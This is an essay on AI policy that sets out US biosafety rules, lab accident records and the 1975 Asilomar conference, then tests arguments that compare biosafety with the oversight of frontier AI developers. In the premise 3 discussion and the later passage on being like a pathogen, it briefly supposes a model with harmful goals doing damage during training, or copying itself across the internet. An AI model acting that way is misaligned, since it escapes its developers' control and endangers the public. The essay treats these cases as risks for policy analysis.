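# Uses and misuses of the biosafety analogy in AI policy argument

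## What biosafety rules require and who enforces them

The biosafety analogy in AI policy uses the rules for handling dangerous microbes to argue about rules for building artificial intelligence. Since 2017, people on several sides of the AI debate have drawn on three parts of biological safety: the graded biosafety levels that laboratories work under, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources), and the dispute over gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities. They cite biosafety both to support and to oppose rules for AI. These arguments depend on assumptions about how biosafety works, and the real system is less uniform than its four numbered levels suggest.

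In a training course for laboratory workers, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) defines biosafety as the use of precautions that reduce a worker's risk of exposure to a microbe and limit contamination of the workplace and, ultimately, the community. The Congressional Research Service told members of Congress in *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* that the American rules developed piecemeal, many of them in response to particular events.

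### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Risk groups rate organisms on a four-level scale. *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft national biosafety policy from the National Institutes of Health, sets out the criteria. Some concern the pathogen, including how severe the illness is, how often it kills, how it spreads, and how small a dose can infect. Others concern the people who might be exposed, such as whether they have immunity and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. *Risk Groups*, a St. Olaf College guide for laboratory workers, summarizes the four groups as rules of thumb: don't drink it, don't touch it, don't breathe it, and don't do it.

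A biosafety level (BSL) rates a laboratory and how people work in it. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below. The examples here come from the CDC course, and most of the precautions come from *Biosafety Levels*, a guide by ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies.

| Level | Example organism | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | A harmless strain of *E. coli* | Standard laboratory practice; surfaces that are easy to clean; coat and gloves as needed |
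| BSL-2 | *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and wound infections | Coat and gloves; self-closing, lockable doors; sinks and eyewash; equipment to decontaminate waste |
| BSL-3 | *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, which causes tuberculosis | All experiments inside ventilated safety cabinets; air that flows from the corridor into the laboratory, never outward |
| BSL-4 | Ebola virus | An isolated zone or separate building; a gas-tight cabinet or a full-body suit with its own air supply; tightly controlled access |

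These four organisms also belong to risk groups 1 to 4, in the same order, which is one reason people confuse risk groups with biosafety levels. Scientists often handle a risk group 3 organism at BSL-3, but NIH allows a lower or higher level depending on what they plan to do with it and whether they have altered it. For example, growing a small culture is less dangerous than spraying the same bacterium into the air, and a virus altered so that it cannot replicate is less dangerous than the original. Somebody has to assess an organism that is missing from the published lists, rather than assume it belongs in risk group 1.

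So the level comes from a judgment about a particular experiment. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the manual that defines the levels, calls "protocol-driven risk assessment" its core principle and adds that no single document could list every combination of risk and remedy.

### One experiment from proposal to approval

Suppose a university researcher with an NIH grant wants to insert a gene that makes the tuberculosis bacterium glow, so that the team can track an infection in living mice. NIH's draft policy of August 2026 describes the steps such a proposal would go through. The policy is not yet in force, but much of the process, including the local review committee, already exists under current rules.

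The researcher makes the first risk assessment, starting with the parent organism, which spreads through the air and can kill. The next step is to assess whether the new gene could make the bacterium more infectious or harder to treat. It probably couldn't if all it does is produce light. Finally, the researcher considers the manipulations, including the work with mice, which adds a risk of needle injuries and bites. The researcher proposes BSL-3, with the matching precautions for animals, and writes a protocol.

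The protocol then goes to the university's institutional biosafety committee, which reviews certain biological experiments before they begin. Under NIH's draft, the committee must have at least five members, including at least two who have no other tie to the university and represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. Because the university runs a BSL-3 laboratory, its biological safety officer must also be a voting member. Members may not help approve a project if they take part in it or have a financial stake in it. The committee does its own risk assessment rather than just approving the researcher's, and it reviews the rooms, the procedures, and the staff's training and expertise.

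If the committee approves the work, it tells the researcher which containment level and conditions apply. Approval lasts at most three years. The committee must review any change that could affect the original assessment before the change is made. The researcher must make sure everyone in the laboratory has suitable training and understands the rules, and the safety officer inspects periodically.

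If a technician pricked a finger with a contaminated needle, the university would have to notify NIH within 24 hours or as soon as it learned of the incident, and send a full report within 30 days. The committee would review what happened and decide whether the laboratory needs further precautions. The university would eventually post the report on its public website, with permitted redactions, alongside NIH's response.

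One decision requires NIH approval. If the researcher later switches to a weakened strain and asks to work at BSL-2, the committee must send NIH its risk assessment and data showing that the strain is weakened, then wait for NIH's decision before granting the first such request.

### Where the force comes from

CDC and NIH have published the BMBL manual since 1984 as a statement of good practice. Its foreword describes it as an advisory document and "not intended to be a regulatory document," although its editors recognize that some people use it as one. Laboratories are obliged to follow it only when something else, usually a grant condition, requires them to.

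For most university science, the rules are enforced through funding. Compliance with the NIH Guidelines, the rules on recombinant and synthetic genetic material that NIH first issued nearly 50 years ago, is a condition of NIH funding. The draft policy would keep this condition and specify that an institution accepting any NIH money must apply the rules to all the biomedical research they cover, including projects that a company or a charity pays for. If the institution broke the rules, NIH could add conditions to its grants, terminate them, or take the breach into account in later funding decisions. NIH could also withdraw its approval of the institution's written assurance of compliance, without which no covered research may proceed. However, the draft does not list routine inspection among NIH's duties, and it relies on the institution's own committee and safety officer for oversight.

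The select-agent regulations, which rest on statutes that Congress passed in 2002, apply to anyone in the United States who possesses, uses or transfers a listed organism or toxin, regardless of who funds the work. The list includes the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus, ricin and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program together. A laboratory must register and pass an inspection before it starts work, and the FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access. Certain experiments, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors rely on, need the program's prior approval.

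Inspectors from the US Federal Select Agent Program can arrive unannounced. The program can suspend all or part of a laboratory's registration, revoke it, or refer a case for civil penalties, and it refers possible crimes to the FBI. In its report for 2024, the program counted 230 registered organizations, 17% of them commercial, and 196 inspections. It suspended or revoked no registrations that year, and referred one organization for investigation over its inventory and records. The program attributes the low numbers to good compliance. They would also be low if inspectors preferred to negotiate corrections, and the program does offer laboratories with systemic problems a voluntary corrective plan, backed by the threat of suspension.

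Workplace law also reaches private companies. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious injury, and a separate federal standard covers work with human blood and similar materials. Federal inspectors can enter a laboratory and propose fines, but they need a court order to shut down a dangerous operation over the employer's objection. The law protects employees and does not provide for advance review of an experiment's risks to people living nearby.

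These instruments leave a wide gap. The Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety with enforceable penalties beyond the select-agent program, and noted that federal policy and guidance generally do not cover privately funded research. The tuberculosis experiment illustrates the gap. *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* was not on the select-agent list at the end of 2024, so a company that took no federal money could have modified it without submitting the plan to a federally required committee or registering with the select-agent program. Workplace law would still have applied, and perhaps state or local rules, which Wolinetz (2024) mentioned in Senate testimony as another possible source of control. Many such companies may well follow the BMBL voluntarily.

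### What NIH proposed in 2026

NIH wants to replace its Guidelines with a policy covering biohazards in general. The current Guidelines would cover the glowing tuberculosis bacterium only because of its inserted gene. They would not apply if the same team infected the same mice with the natural bacterium. The new policy would cover unmodified organisms that cause human disease, along with toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that spread and destroy brain tissue). It would drop genetically modified plants, and plant pathogens that do not make people ill.

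The proposal loosens some controls and tightens others, as a comparison table from NIH (2026) makes plain:

- **Review:** At present the full committee must do all the reviewing. One member or a small group could in future approve listed kinds of lower-risk work, including research with unmodified risk group 2 organisms.
- **Lower containment:** Committees now need NIH's approval before lowering the containment level for any project. They could decide for themselves on risk group 2 organisms, and on risk group 3 and 4 organisms that NIH had already cleared for work at the lower level.
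- **Openness:** Members of the public can now obtain incident reports through freedom-of-information requests. Institutions would have to post them online, including reports of minor incidents that never go to NIH.

The draft also provides for a national center to collect confidential reports of near misses. NIH would promise not to use those reports for enforcement unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment. People who expect punishment tend to keep quiet about small failures, which are the least harmful way to discover weaknesses in a safety system.

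The proposal would still not bind privately funded laboratories. NIH can attach conditions only to its own funding, so it encourages other laboratories to follow the policy and has asked the public how to get more of them to do so. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. The new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the existing Guidelines will govern until at least the spring of 2027.

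### What is known about accidents

Laboratories with all these precautions still have accidents. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, a term that includes any exposure of a worker and any escape past the primary barriers. Nobody fell ill, but employers provided medical checks or treatment to 945 people, 876 of whom worked at places that had not registered with the program. These were largely clinical and diagnostic laboratories, where staff can handle a patient's sample on an open bench before anyone knows what is in it. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites an earlier American count of 639 release reports between 2004 and 2010. Eleven of them involved infections, none of which were fatal or passed on to anyone else.

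Worldwide figures are rougher. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) identified 309 infected people, eight of whom died. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues), a newer search that ran to 2024, found 712 human cases in 250 reports. Both count only cases that someone chose to publish. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. Nobody can turn the totals into a rate without knowing how many people do such work and for how many hours. Canada, which licenses facilities that handle human pathogens, has better data. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 63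 confirmed exposure incidents affecting 85 people in one year.

High containment does not guarantee safety either. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes six documented escapes of the SARS virus, one from a BSL-3 laboratory in Singapore, four from a single BSL-3 laboratory in Beijing and one from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taipei. The Singapore case began in August 2003, when a graduate student working on West Nile virus caught SARS from contaminated samples. The student exposed 84 people at home, at work, in hospital and elsewhere. Of these, 25 went into home quarantine, and none caught the disease. Investigators found poor records, missing or defective equipment, and a student with too little training in BSL-3 procedures. The laboratory was designated BSL-3 but did not maintain the routine practices that the designation is supposed to indicate. Chatham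 House likewise attributes most accidents to avoidable human error and inadequate procedures.

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People disagree about how to oversee them because they have largely written their own safety rules and judged their own compliance, and because they use private money that no funding agency can withdraw. There is also no agreement on which outsiders, if any, should be able to inspect the work and stop it.

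## How to test an argument from analogy

An argument from analogy uses a familiar case, called the source, to reach a conclusion about a less familiar one, called the target. When people argue from biosafety to AI policy, biosafety is the source and AI is the target. They point to a feature that the two share, add that biosafety has a certain rule because of that feature, and conclude that AI should have a similar rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes the general form and notes that the premises usually give the conclusion some support without proving it.

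The claim that "laboratories handling the deadliest pathogens need outside approval, so frontier developers should too" has a clear source, target and conclusion, but it omits the feature that the source and target share. The speaker probably means that both kinds of work could kill people who never agreed to the risk, but might instead mean that both are too technical for the public to judge. Those are different arguments, and evidence against one may not weaken the other.

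An argument from analogy depends on whether the cases share the features that justified the original conclusion, not on how many similarities they have. In 1932 Britain's House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could have foreseen the harm, and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. A court later applied the same principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to apply it to a worker injured by a defective crane, because the worker had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A lift is much more like a crane than like ginger beer, but the decisions depended on whether the injured person could have checked for the danger.

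The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two conditions for an argument from analogy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends over counting similarities. In the source case, the shared feature must be clearly connected to the further fact that someone wants to carry over. The target case must also not differ in a way that would break that connection.

How much support an argument from analogy needs depends on its conclusion. In 1934 a pharmacologist noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve in a way previously seen only with morphine. This was a good reason to test meperidine as a painkiller, which it turned out to be, but would have been a poor reason to start prescribing it. Similarly, "governments should study laboratory licensing before they write AI rules" needs much less support than "governments should license AI developers."

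### Explaining, justifying and lending credibility

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different things. An analogy can be used only to explain an idea. For example, a capability threshold is a stated ability of an AI model that is supposed to trigger stronger safeguards, and someone might explain it by comparing it to a genetic change that moves an experiment from BSL-2 to BSL-3. A legislator who hears this comparison learns what a threshold is, but not whether thresholds make AI safer.

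People can also use an analogy to justify a rule, as in the claim about outside approval. The analogy is then part of an argument that can fail.

Finally, an analogy can lend a rule credibility, and a name alone may be enough. When Anthropic called its tiers AI Safety Levels, a name modelled loosely on biosafety levels, some readers may have thought of airlocks and inspectors without anyone arguing that the two systems were alike. There is some evidence that wording can shift opinion in this way. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Matthijs Maas, Institute for Law & AI, 2023) describes a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher law enforcement, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health. A majority in both groups still chose law enforcement, though the metaphor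 changed the size of that majority.

One sentence can serve all of these purposes at once, and a listener who finds an explanation clear may conclude that the rule is justified.

### Borrowed legitimacy

A rule has borrowed legitimacy when people trust it more because it resembles a trusted system, such as biosafety, but it lacks the real features on which their trust in that system rests and has nothing else that does the same job. For biosafety, such a feature might be inspectors who can suspend a laboratory's registration. A company may sincerely admire biosafety, with no intent to mislead, and still receive trust that its rules have not earned.

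Suppose an AI company announces four safety levels and calls them "biosafety levels for AI." Its own staff assign the levels, and no outsider can check their work. Federal inspectors visit laboratories that keep Ebola virus, so some readers may assume that somebody inspects the company too. Those readers would be trusting the company because of oversight that only the laboratories have.

An AI company could borrow biosafety levels honestly. It could adopt inspections along with the levels, or copy only the levels and say plainly that its own staff assign them and that nobody outside the company can overrule the decision. The levels might still help employees match precautions to dangers, and readers would know how much to trust them.

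A comparison can also be imperfect without being misleading. If the company gave independent inspectors the power to halt its work, it would still lack a biosafety lab's protective suits and filtered air, but readers would not have been relying on it to have them.

Development economists have studied a similar problem in governments. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for copying the outward forms of institutions that work elsewhere to hide that one's own do not. Donors can unintentionally encourage this by rewarding an organization for adopting "best practice" without checking whether it performs any better. Pritchett and colleagues accept copying in some cases, such as using a vaccine developed elsewhere, because an effective vaccine works in any country. But copying tends to fail for services that depend on large numbers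 of people using their judgment, such as teaching and health care. In biosafety, the numbered levels are much easier to copy than an inspector who knows what to look for and is willing to refuse permission.

### The four questions

The four-question test can be applied to any argument that uses biosafety to support or oppose an AI rule:

1. Which feature of biosafety does the argument rely on?
2. Does biosafety really have that feature?
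3. Does AI share it?
4. Does the proposed rule reproduce it?

The feature often combines a danger with a way of controlling it, as in "the work could kill outsiders, and inspectors can make it safer." In that case, the answer to question 3 is yes only if the danger exists in AI and the control could work there. The answer to question 4 depends on whether the text of the rule provides the control.

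People often skip question 2 because they assume biosafety is stricter than it is. A university's own committee reviews most risky biology work, and federal officials approve only certain experiments. Someone who argues that AI companies should submit every risky experiment to the government because biologists do would therefore be wrong about what biologists do.

An argument that fails the test does not support its rule, but the rule may still be good for other reasons. If the argument fails only question 4, biosafety may support a stronger rule than the one proposed.

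### A worked example

Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023), in *Catching bugs*, make a careful version of the argument for outside approval. They studied the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers and inspects American laboratories that hold listed pathogens, and concluded that it is a good precedent for licensing AI developers in some respects. One reason is that it covers research, whereas most licensing systems apply only when a company wants to sell or release a product. Written out in full, the argument might run:

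1. An American laboratory needs outside approval before it works with the deadliest pathogens.
2. Approval makes people outside the laboratory safer, because inspectors can recognize dangerous practices and refuse permission.
3. A frontier developer's work could also kill many people outside the company.
4. Inspectors could recognize the dangers in that work, and refusing permission would prevent the harm.
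5. The added safety would be worth the delay and expense.
6. Therefore, frontier developers should need outside approval.

**Premise 1** is true of organisms on the select-agent list, whoever pays for the research, but not of every pathogen that could cause a disaster. Anderson-Samways and Acharya point out that the list covers organisms already known to be dangerous, and that a newly engineered pathogen could be worse than any of them.

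**Premise 2** has some support. The program suspended or revoked 10 registrations between 2003 and 2016, and about 300 organizations were registered in 2016. Between 2014 and 2021 it received 113 requests for experiments that might need special approval. Twenty did need it, and the program refused eight of those because they could have made a disease harder to control. Three former CDC officials told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that registration was effective, although all three had worked with the program and might be expected to think so. The program sometimes refuses or withdraws permission, but estimating how many accidents it has prevented would require a comparison with similar laboratories that nobody inspected.

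People who say that AI is only software and cannot cause mass death reject **Premise 3**. Only evidence about AI, not facts about laboratories, can answer that objection. A narrower objection is that AI does its harm after release, so training needs no approval. A vial of anthrax is dangerous as soon as a laboratory has it. The case that AI is dangerous before release is less direct. Anderson-Samways and Acharya mention that someone could steal a model during development and, more speculatively, that a model with harmful goals could cause damage while still in training. A critic who rejects both possibilities could accept a requirement for approval before release but oppose one before training.

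**Premise 4** faces the most serious objections. Inspectors of a tuberculosis laboratory know what the bacterium does and which precautions work, but an unreleased AI model may have abilities that its own developer has not discovered. Biologists have a similar problem with new organisms. In 2010 a National Research Council panel concluded that it would be many decades before regulators could reliably predict from a pathogen's genome how dangerous it would be. So a new frontier model resembles an unlisted, engineered pathogen, which the select-agent program handles badly. Canada may be a better source for the analogy, because its licensing rules also require laboratories to assess the risks of engineered pathogens.

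In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) complain about the "vague metaphors" used to compare AI regulation to the US Food and Drug Administration, and they list the conditions that drug approval depends on. Regulators can identify the product and the company responsible for it, they can see that tests are taking place, and they know most of what could go wrong. For example, many drugs damage the liver, and there are standard ways to measure that damage. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions, because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and many people help to build and adapt a system.

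Another objection to premise 4 is that refusing permission would not prevent the harm. *AI Biorisk*, an essay critical of mandatory AI rules, describes software as a form of knowledge whose spread governments cannot easily control. This objection is strong against any rule meant to keep an ability from everyone permanently, but weaker against a rule for the few companies that can afford to train the most capable models. The essay answers that today's frontier abilities soon become ordinary. If so, requiring approval would delay the harm, and the value of the delay would depend on what people did with the time.

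**Premise 5** is about the burden on research. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had spent research money on required security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules were affecting their collaborations. One of the former officials described a colleague who faced a year's wait for registration, which would be a long delay in AI. But Anderson-Samways and Acharya also cite a literature review that found contradictory evidence on whether the program held back research.

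Even if all five premises are true, someone still has to read the proposed rule to check that it fits them. One bill might let government inspectors forbid a training run, while another might let a company hire a reviewer and ignore the advice. Supporters could advertise either as "outside approval, like a high-containment laboratory." Only the first bill includes the power to refuse that premise 2 relies on, so any trust the second gained from the comparison would be borrowed legitimacy.

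### Manheim and Byrnes on which differences count

In 2024 the researcher David Manheim published a post called *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. Manheim accepted that comparisons can be useful, but thought that the differences between the two risks were more compelling than the similarities, and described three:

- **Attack surface**, meaning the ways in which a threat can do harm. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defenses. AI could do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, politics and the economy, as well as through people's bodies, and few of these are known to be robust.
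- **Mitigation.** The world has public health systems, decades of work on laboratory accidents, and a treaty banning biological weapons. Manheim described the ways of reducing AI risk as poorly understood and almost entirely theoretical.
- **Standards.** People who work with pathogens know what to report and to whom, and they have clear safety procedures, which they have a personal reason to follow. In AI, Manheim saw no agreed standards for developing risky systems and no body to receive reports.

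Some readers disputed the details. One pointed out that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems, and another doubted that any immunologist would call the immune system well understood.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to the whole approach. Byrnes argued that a difference counts against an analogy only if someone's point depends on it, and that differences in general cannot be "compelling," any more than "mathematical operations can be moist or dry." For example, Steve and David are alike if the subject is anatomy, but probably not if it is taste in films. Byrnes worried that people would use the post to dismiss good arguments, such as the argument that governments could neglect AI risk even after a disaster, since they still spend too little on preventing pandemics after COVID-19. That argument is about how governments behave and does not depend on any resemblance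 between software and viruses.

Manheim replied that careful people may separate the relevant similarities from the irrelevant ones, but that many people were not doing so. Manheim objected to the general claim that AI needs to be regulated the way pathogens are, but not to specific claims, such as that COVID-19 showed the need to act early against something that grows exponentially. Manheim later suggested changing the title to say "often unhelpful" or "misleading as a general analogy," and Byrnes agreed that either would be an improvement.

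Byrnes is right about the logic, which the ginger beer cases illustrate, and Manheim is right about the general claim. When a speaker does not say which feature matters, a critic has little choice but to list the differences and ask which of them affect the argument.

Manheim's own contrasts weaken the argument for outside approval in some ways and strengthen it in others. The wide attack surface is a problem for premise 4, because inspectors would have more kinds of harm to look for. The shortage of standards is also a problem for premise 4, because inspectors need standards to inspect against, but it would shrink as people wrote them. The contrast in mitigation helps the argument, because checking beforehand matters more if the world has few ways to limit the damage afterwards. Part of the contrast in standards helps too, because if AI developers have no equivalent of the biologist's fear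 of catching the disease, there is less reason to rely on them to follow safety rules voluntarily.

### Other comparisons people could have chosen

Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, argued more broadly in 2024 that most analogies about AI risk are misleading because people treat them as evidence, when they establish almost nothing about how real AI systems will behave. One of Barnett's ten examples was the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's comparison of AI to an engineered virus that becomes harder to contain once it gets out. Barnett also thought that people choose their analogies selectively. For example, someone who wants to show that a well-raised AI could turn on its owners compares it to a chimpanzee, although in Barnett's view a golden retriever would be just as valid a comparison.

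Barnett would reserve analogies for explaining and illustrating ideas. In Barnett's view, anyone who uses them as evidence should collect all the relevant cases, including the inconvenient ones, and otherwise argue directly from facts about AI. One reader replied that direct arguments contain hidden comparisons too. For example, Barnett had called one forecast a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, which assumes that the future will continue in a straight line from the past.

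The complaint about selection applies to rules as well as forecasts. Someone who wants outside approval for AI can point to Ebola laboratories or new drugs, while an opponent can point to ordinary software, which companies release without asking anyone. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a collection of comparisons that also directs readers to Barnett's warning, includes the argument that governments should regulate AI as they regulate cigarettes, because both may do more harm than good.

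Maas collected 55 analogies for AI. The list includes a brain, an alien, a tool, a weapon and the new electricity, but not a pathogen. The choice of analogy can have legal consequences. In the United States, a company might escape liability for some of the false things its chatbot produces if the chatbot counts as a kind of search engine, but might not if it counts as a creator of content. Maas does not think there is a correct metaphor, and suggests asking what a metaphor hides and which others someone could have used. Those questions fill a gap in the four-question test, because an argument could pass all four and still leave out an equally good comparison that supports the opposite conclusion.

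### Being like a pathogen and helping to make one

The claim "AI could help someone make a pathogen" is about cause and effect, unlike the comparison "AI is like a pathogen." The causal claim could be true even if AI and pathogens had nothing in common, just as a laboratory freezer helps people keep viruses without being like a virus.

The two claims need different evidence. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as help make a weapon. A researcher who led this work at OpenAI wrote in Lawfare that these tests were meant to be an early warning system, and that the warning has now come. That is evidence that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, but not that a model can spread from one computer to another, or that nobody could contain it if it did. A model that copied itself across the internet would resemble a pathogen in an important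 way, but it might be unable to help with virology.

The remedies differ too. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* warns that AI may lead more hobbyists and poorly resourced laboratories to work with dangerous material, often without meaning any harm. Safety training, physical containment and near-miss reporting could all help. These are ordinary biosafety measures for people who handle microbes, so recommending them requires no analogy. Someone worried about a model that spreads like a pathogen would instead want to control the model, for instance by limiting its internet access.

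Evidence that AI could help make a pathogen supports premise 3, that a frontier developer's work could kill many people outside the company. It does not support premise 4, because inspectors might still fail to recognize a dangerous model in time. Refuting the bioweapon warnings, which were in dispute again in 2026, would not show that AI is safe in other respects. Manheim's post explicitly left aside how the two risks interact. Even if all three of its contrasts are correct, someone could still use AI to make a pathogen.

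## What the 1975 Asilomar conference did and how AI debates have used it

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center on the California coast to decide whether to resume experiments that their field had voluntarily stopped. They agreed to go ahead under graded safety rules, which NIH turned into guidelines the next year. AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 and named a set of principles after the place. In 2023 an open letter cited those principles in support of a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

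### The moratorium of 1974

By 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues had joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer in animals, to DNA from the bacterium *E. coli*. The obvious next step was to put the hybrid into living *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the work from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned Berg to object. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, reports that Berg was annoyed, but put the experiment off after talking to colleagues who thought the danger was small and could not say it was zero.

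In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a scientific conference about a much easier method, which could join DNA from any two organisms. Attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg's committee responded with an open letter, which *Science* printed on July 26, 1974.

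The committee asked scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on experiments that spliced in DNA from tumor-causing or other animal viruses. It asked only for caution in putting animal DNA into bacteria. David Baltimore, a committee member, later explained that the case against this third kind of experiment was vaguer, and that pressing it would have made the whole request harder to accept. Some of the people with the most to lose from a delay signed the request, including Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose method had made the work easy.

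No law or grant condition backed the request for a moratorium. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that everyone observed it anyway, although many scientists disliked it.

### Who met in 1975 and what they left out

The National Library of Medicine counts 150 scientists at the meeting, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. More than fifty participants came from outside the United States. Eli Lilly, a major producer of insulin, sent people because bacteria might one day make the drug. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, objected that most participants came from disciplines that stood to benefit from the research. Few came from the health sciences, and nobody represented environmental interests.

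Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and the use of the new technique in weapons. Berg and Singer later defended the first exclusion by saying that time was short and such applications were still speculative. On weapons, Berg told Grace that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare. One working group raised the subject anyway and urged governments to adopt a treaty banning the military use of altered microbes.

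The participants nearly left without an agreement. On the last evening, law professor Roger Dworkin explained who might have to pay if the research hurt someone. The scientists also learned that Labor Department inspectors could enter their laboratories and penalize them, under the same workplace law that covers private laboratories today. Berg recalled that some of the audience "blanched." People who had wanted simply to carry on accepted that they had to recommend something.

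The organizers presented a draft the next morning. They had decided against a vote because they expected to lose it, but one of them, Sydney Brenner, asked for one anyway. No more than five or six people raised their hands against any part of the draft. Cohen, who voted no, remembered that people with contrary views were afraid to voice them at the meeting. Others complained that the organizers changed the text afterwards.

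### Four levels of containment

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out two principles. Scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The statement described four levels of containment, each adding to the one below.

| Level | Experiments it was meant for | Main precautions added |
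|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be very small | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection |
| Low risk | New combinations unlikely to cause disease or upset the environment | No pipetting by mouth; staff-only access; safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate risk | A real chance of producing something harmful | Gloves; air pressure that keeps air from flowing out; bacteria poorly able to grow outside the laboratory |
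| High risk | Possible severe harm to people or the environment | Airlocks; showers on leaving; treatment of air and waste; rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Some of these precautions were basic because many newcomers to the field were biochemists who had never handled germs. They were used to sucking liquids up a glass tube by mouth and pouring cultures down the sink.

Berg and colleagues expected the biggest gain in safety to come from bacteria that scientists weakened so they would die outside the laboratory. They also listed experiments that nobody should attempt with the containment then available. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous organisms, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 liters of any culture that could make a harmful product. They wanted precautions to start strict and change as evidence came in, and they proposed annual meetings to reassess the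 risks.

A committee at NIH then spent more than a year writing the official guidelines. Forty-eight biologists petitioned against one draft, which they thought had weakened the standards agreed at Asilomar, and the committee reconsidered it. The guidelines NIH issued in mid-1976 had four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, scientists had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the lab.

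Today's biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, descend from this scheme. The Asilomar scientists adapted the scheme's strictest level from facilities that already existed for highly infectious natural germs.

### Why Congress passed no law

The guidelines bound anyone who took NIH money, but companies could legally ignore them. Baltimore told Grace that NIH then supplied more than 90% of research funding, and that two large private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, agreed to follow its lead.

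Some people thought this was too weak. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, banned some of the research for three months and then extended the ban to six. It also set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Members of Congress proposed federal controls. Berg remembered a senator from Arkansas who admitted he had never got through high school chemistry but wanted to prohibit the work as the most dangerous in the country's history. Prominent researchers, including conference organizer Maxine Singer, testified against the federal bills, and none passed.

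Berg gave two explanations at different times for why Congress lost interest. In 1995 Berg and Singer credited the scientists' openness and the public discussion that followed. In a later interview, which Grace quotes, Berg said that what "obliterated the concerns" was the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech and its first sale of stock. Once legislators saw an industry coming, a ban looked contrary to their own interests. Both explanations could be true, but the second is much less flattering to self-regulation, because it means Congress lost interest for a reason unrelated to safety.

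NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years, as experience with altered bacteria revealed no serious harm. Berg and Singer wrote that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught them. In 2026, NIH proposed to replace what remains of the guidelines.

### What people have concluded from it

In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the conference left behind an approach to scientific self-regulation more than any particular rules. People who admire that approach have good evidence. Scientists raised the alarm themselves and stopped work without being forced to. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation from NIH's advisory committee. The scientists' rules were also easier to loosen than a statute would have been.

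The scientists at Asilomar governed themselves under heavy pressure. They had just heard about lawsuits and federal inspectors, they expected Congress to act if they didn't, and from 1976 their main funder could withdraw their funding. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that researchers saw risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Pollack, whose phone call started the debate, admitted that worrying was easy for someone whose own research did not need the technique. Boyer later thought the effort to head off government regulation had been self-serving.

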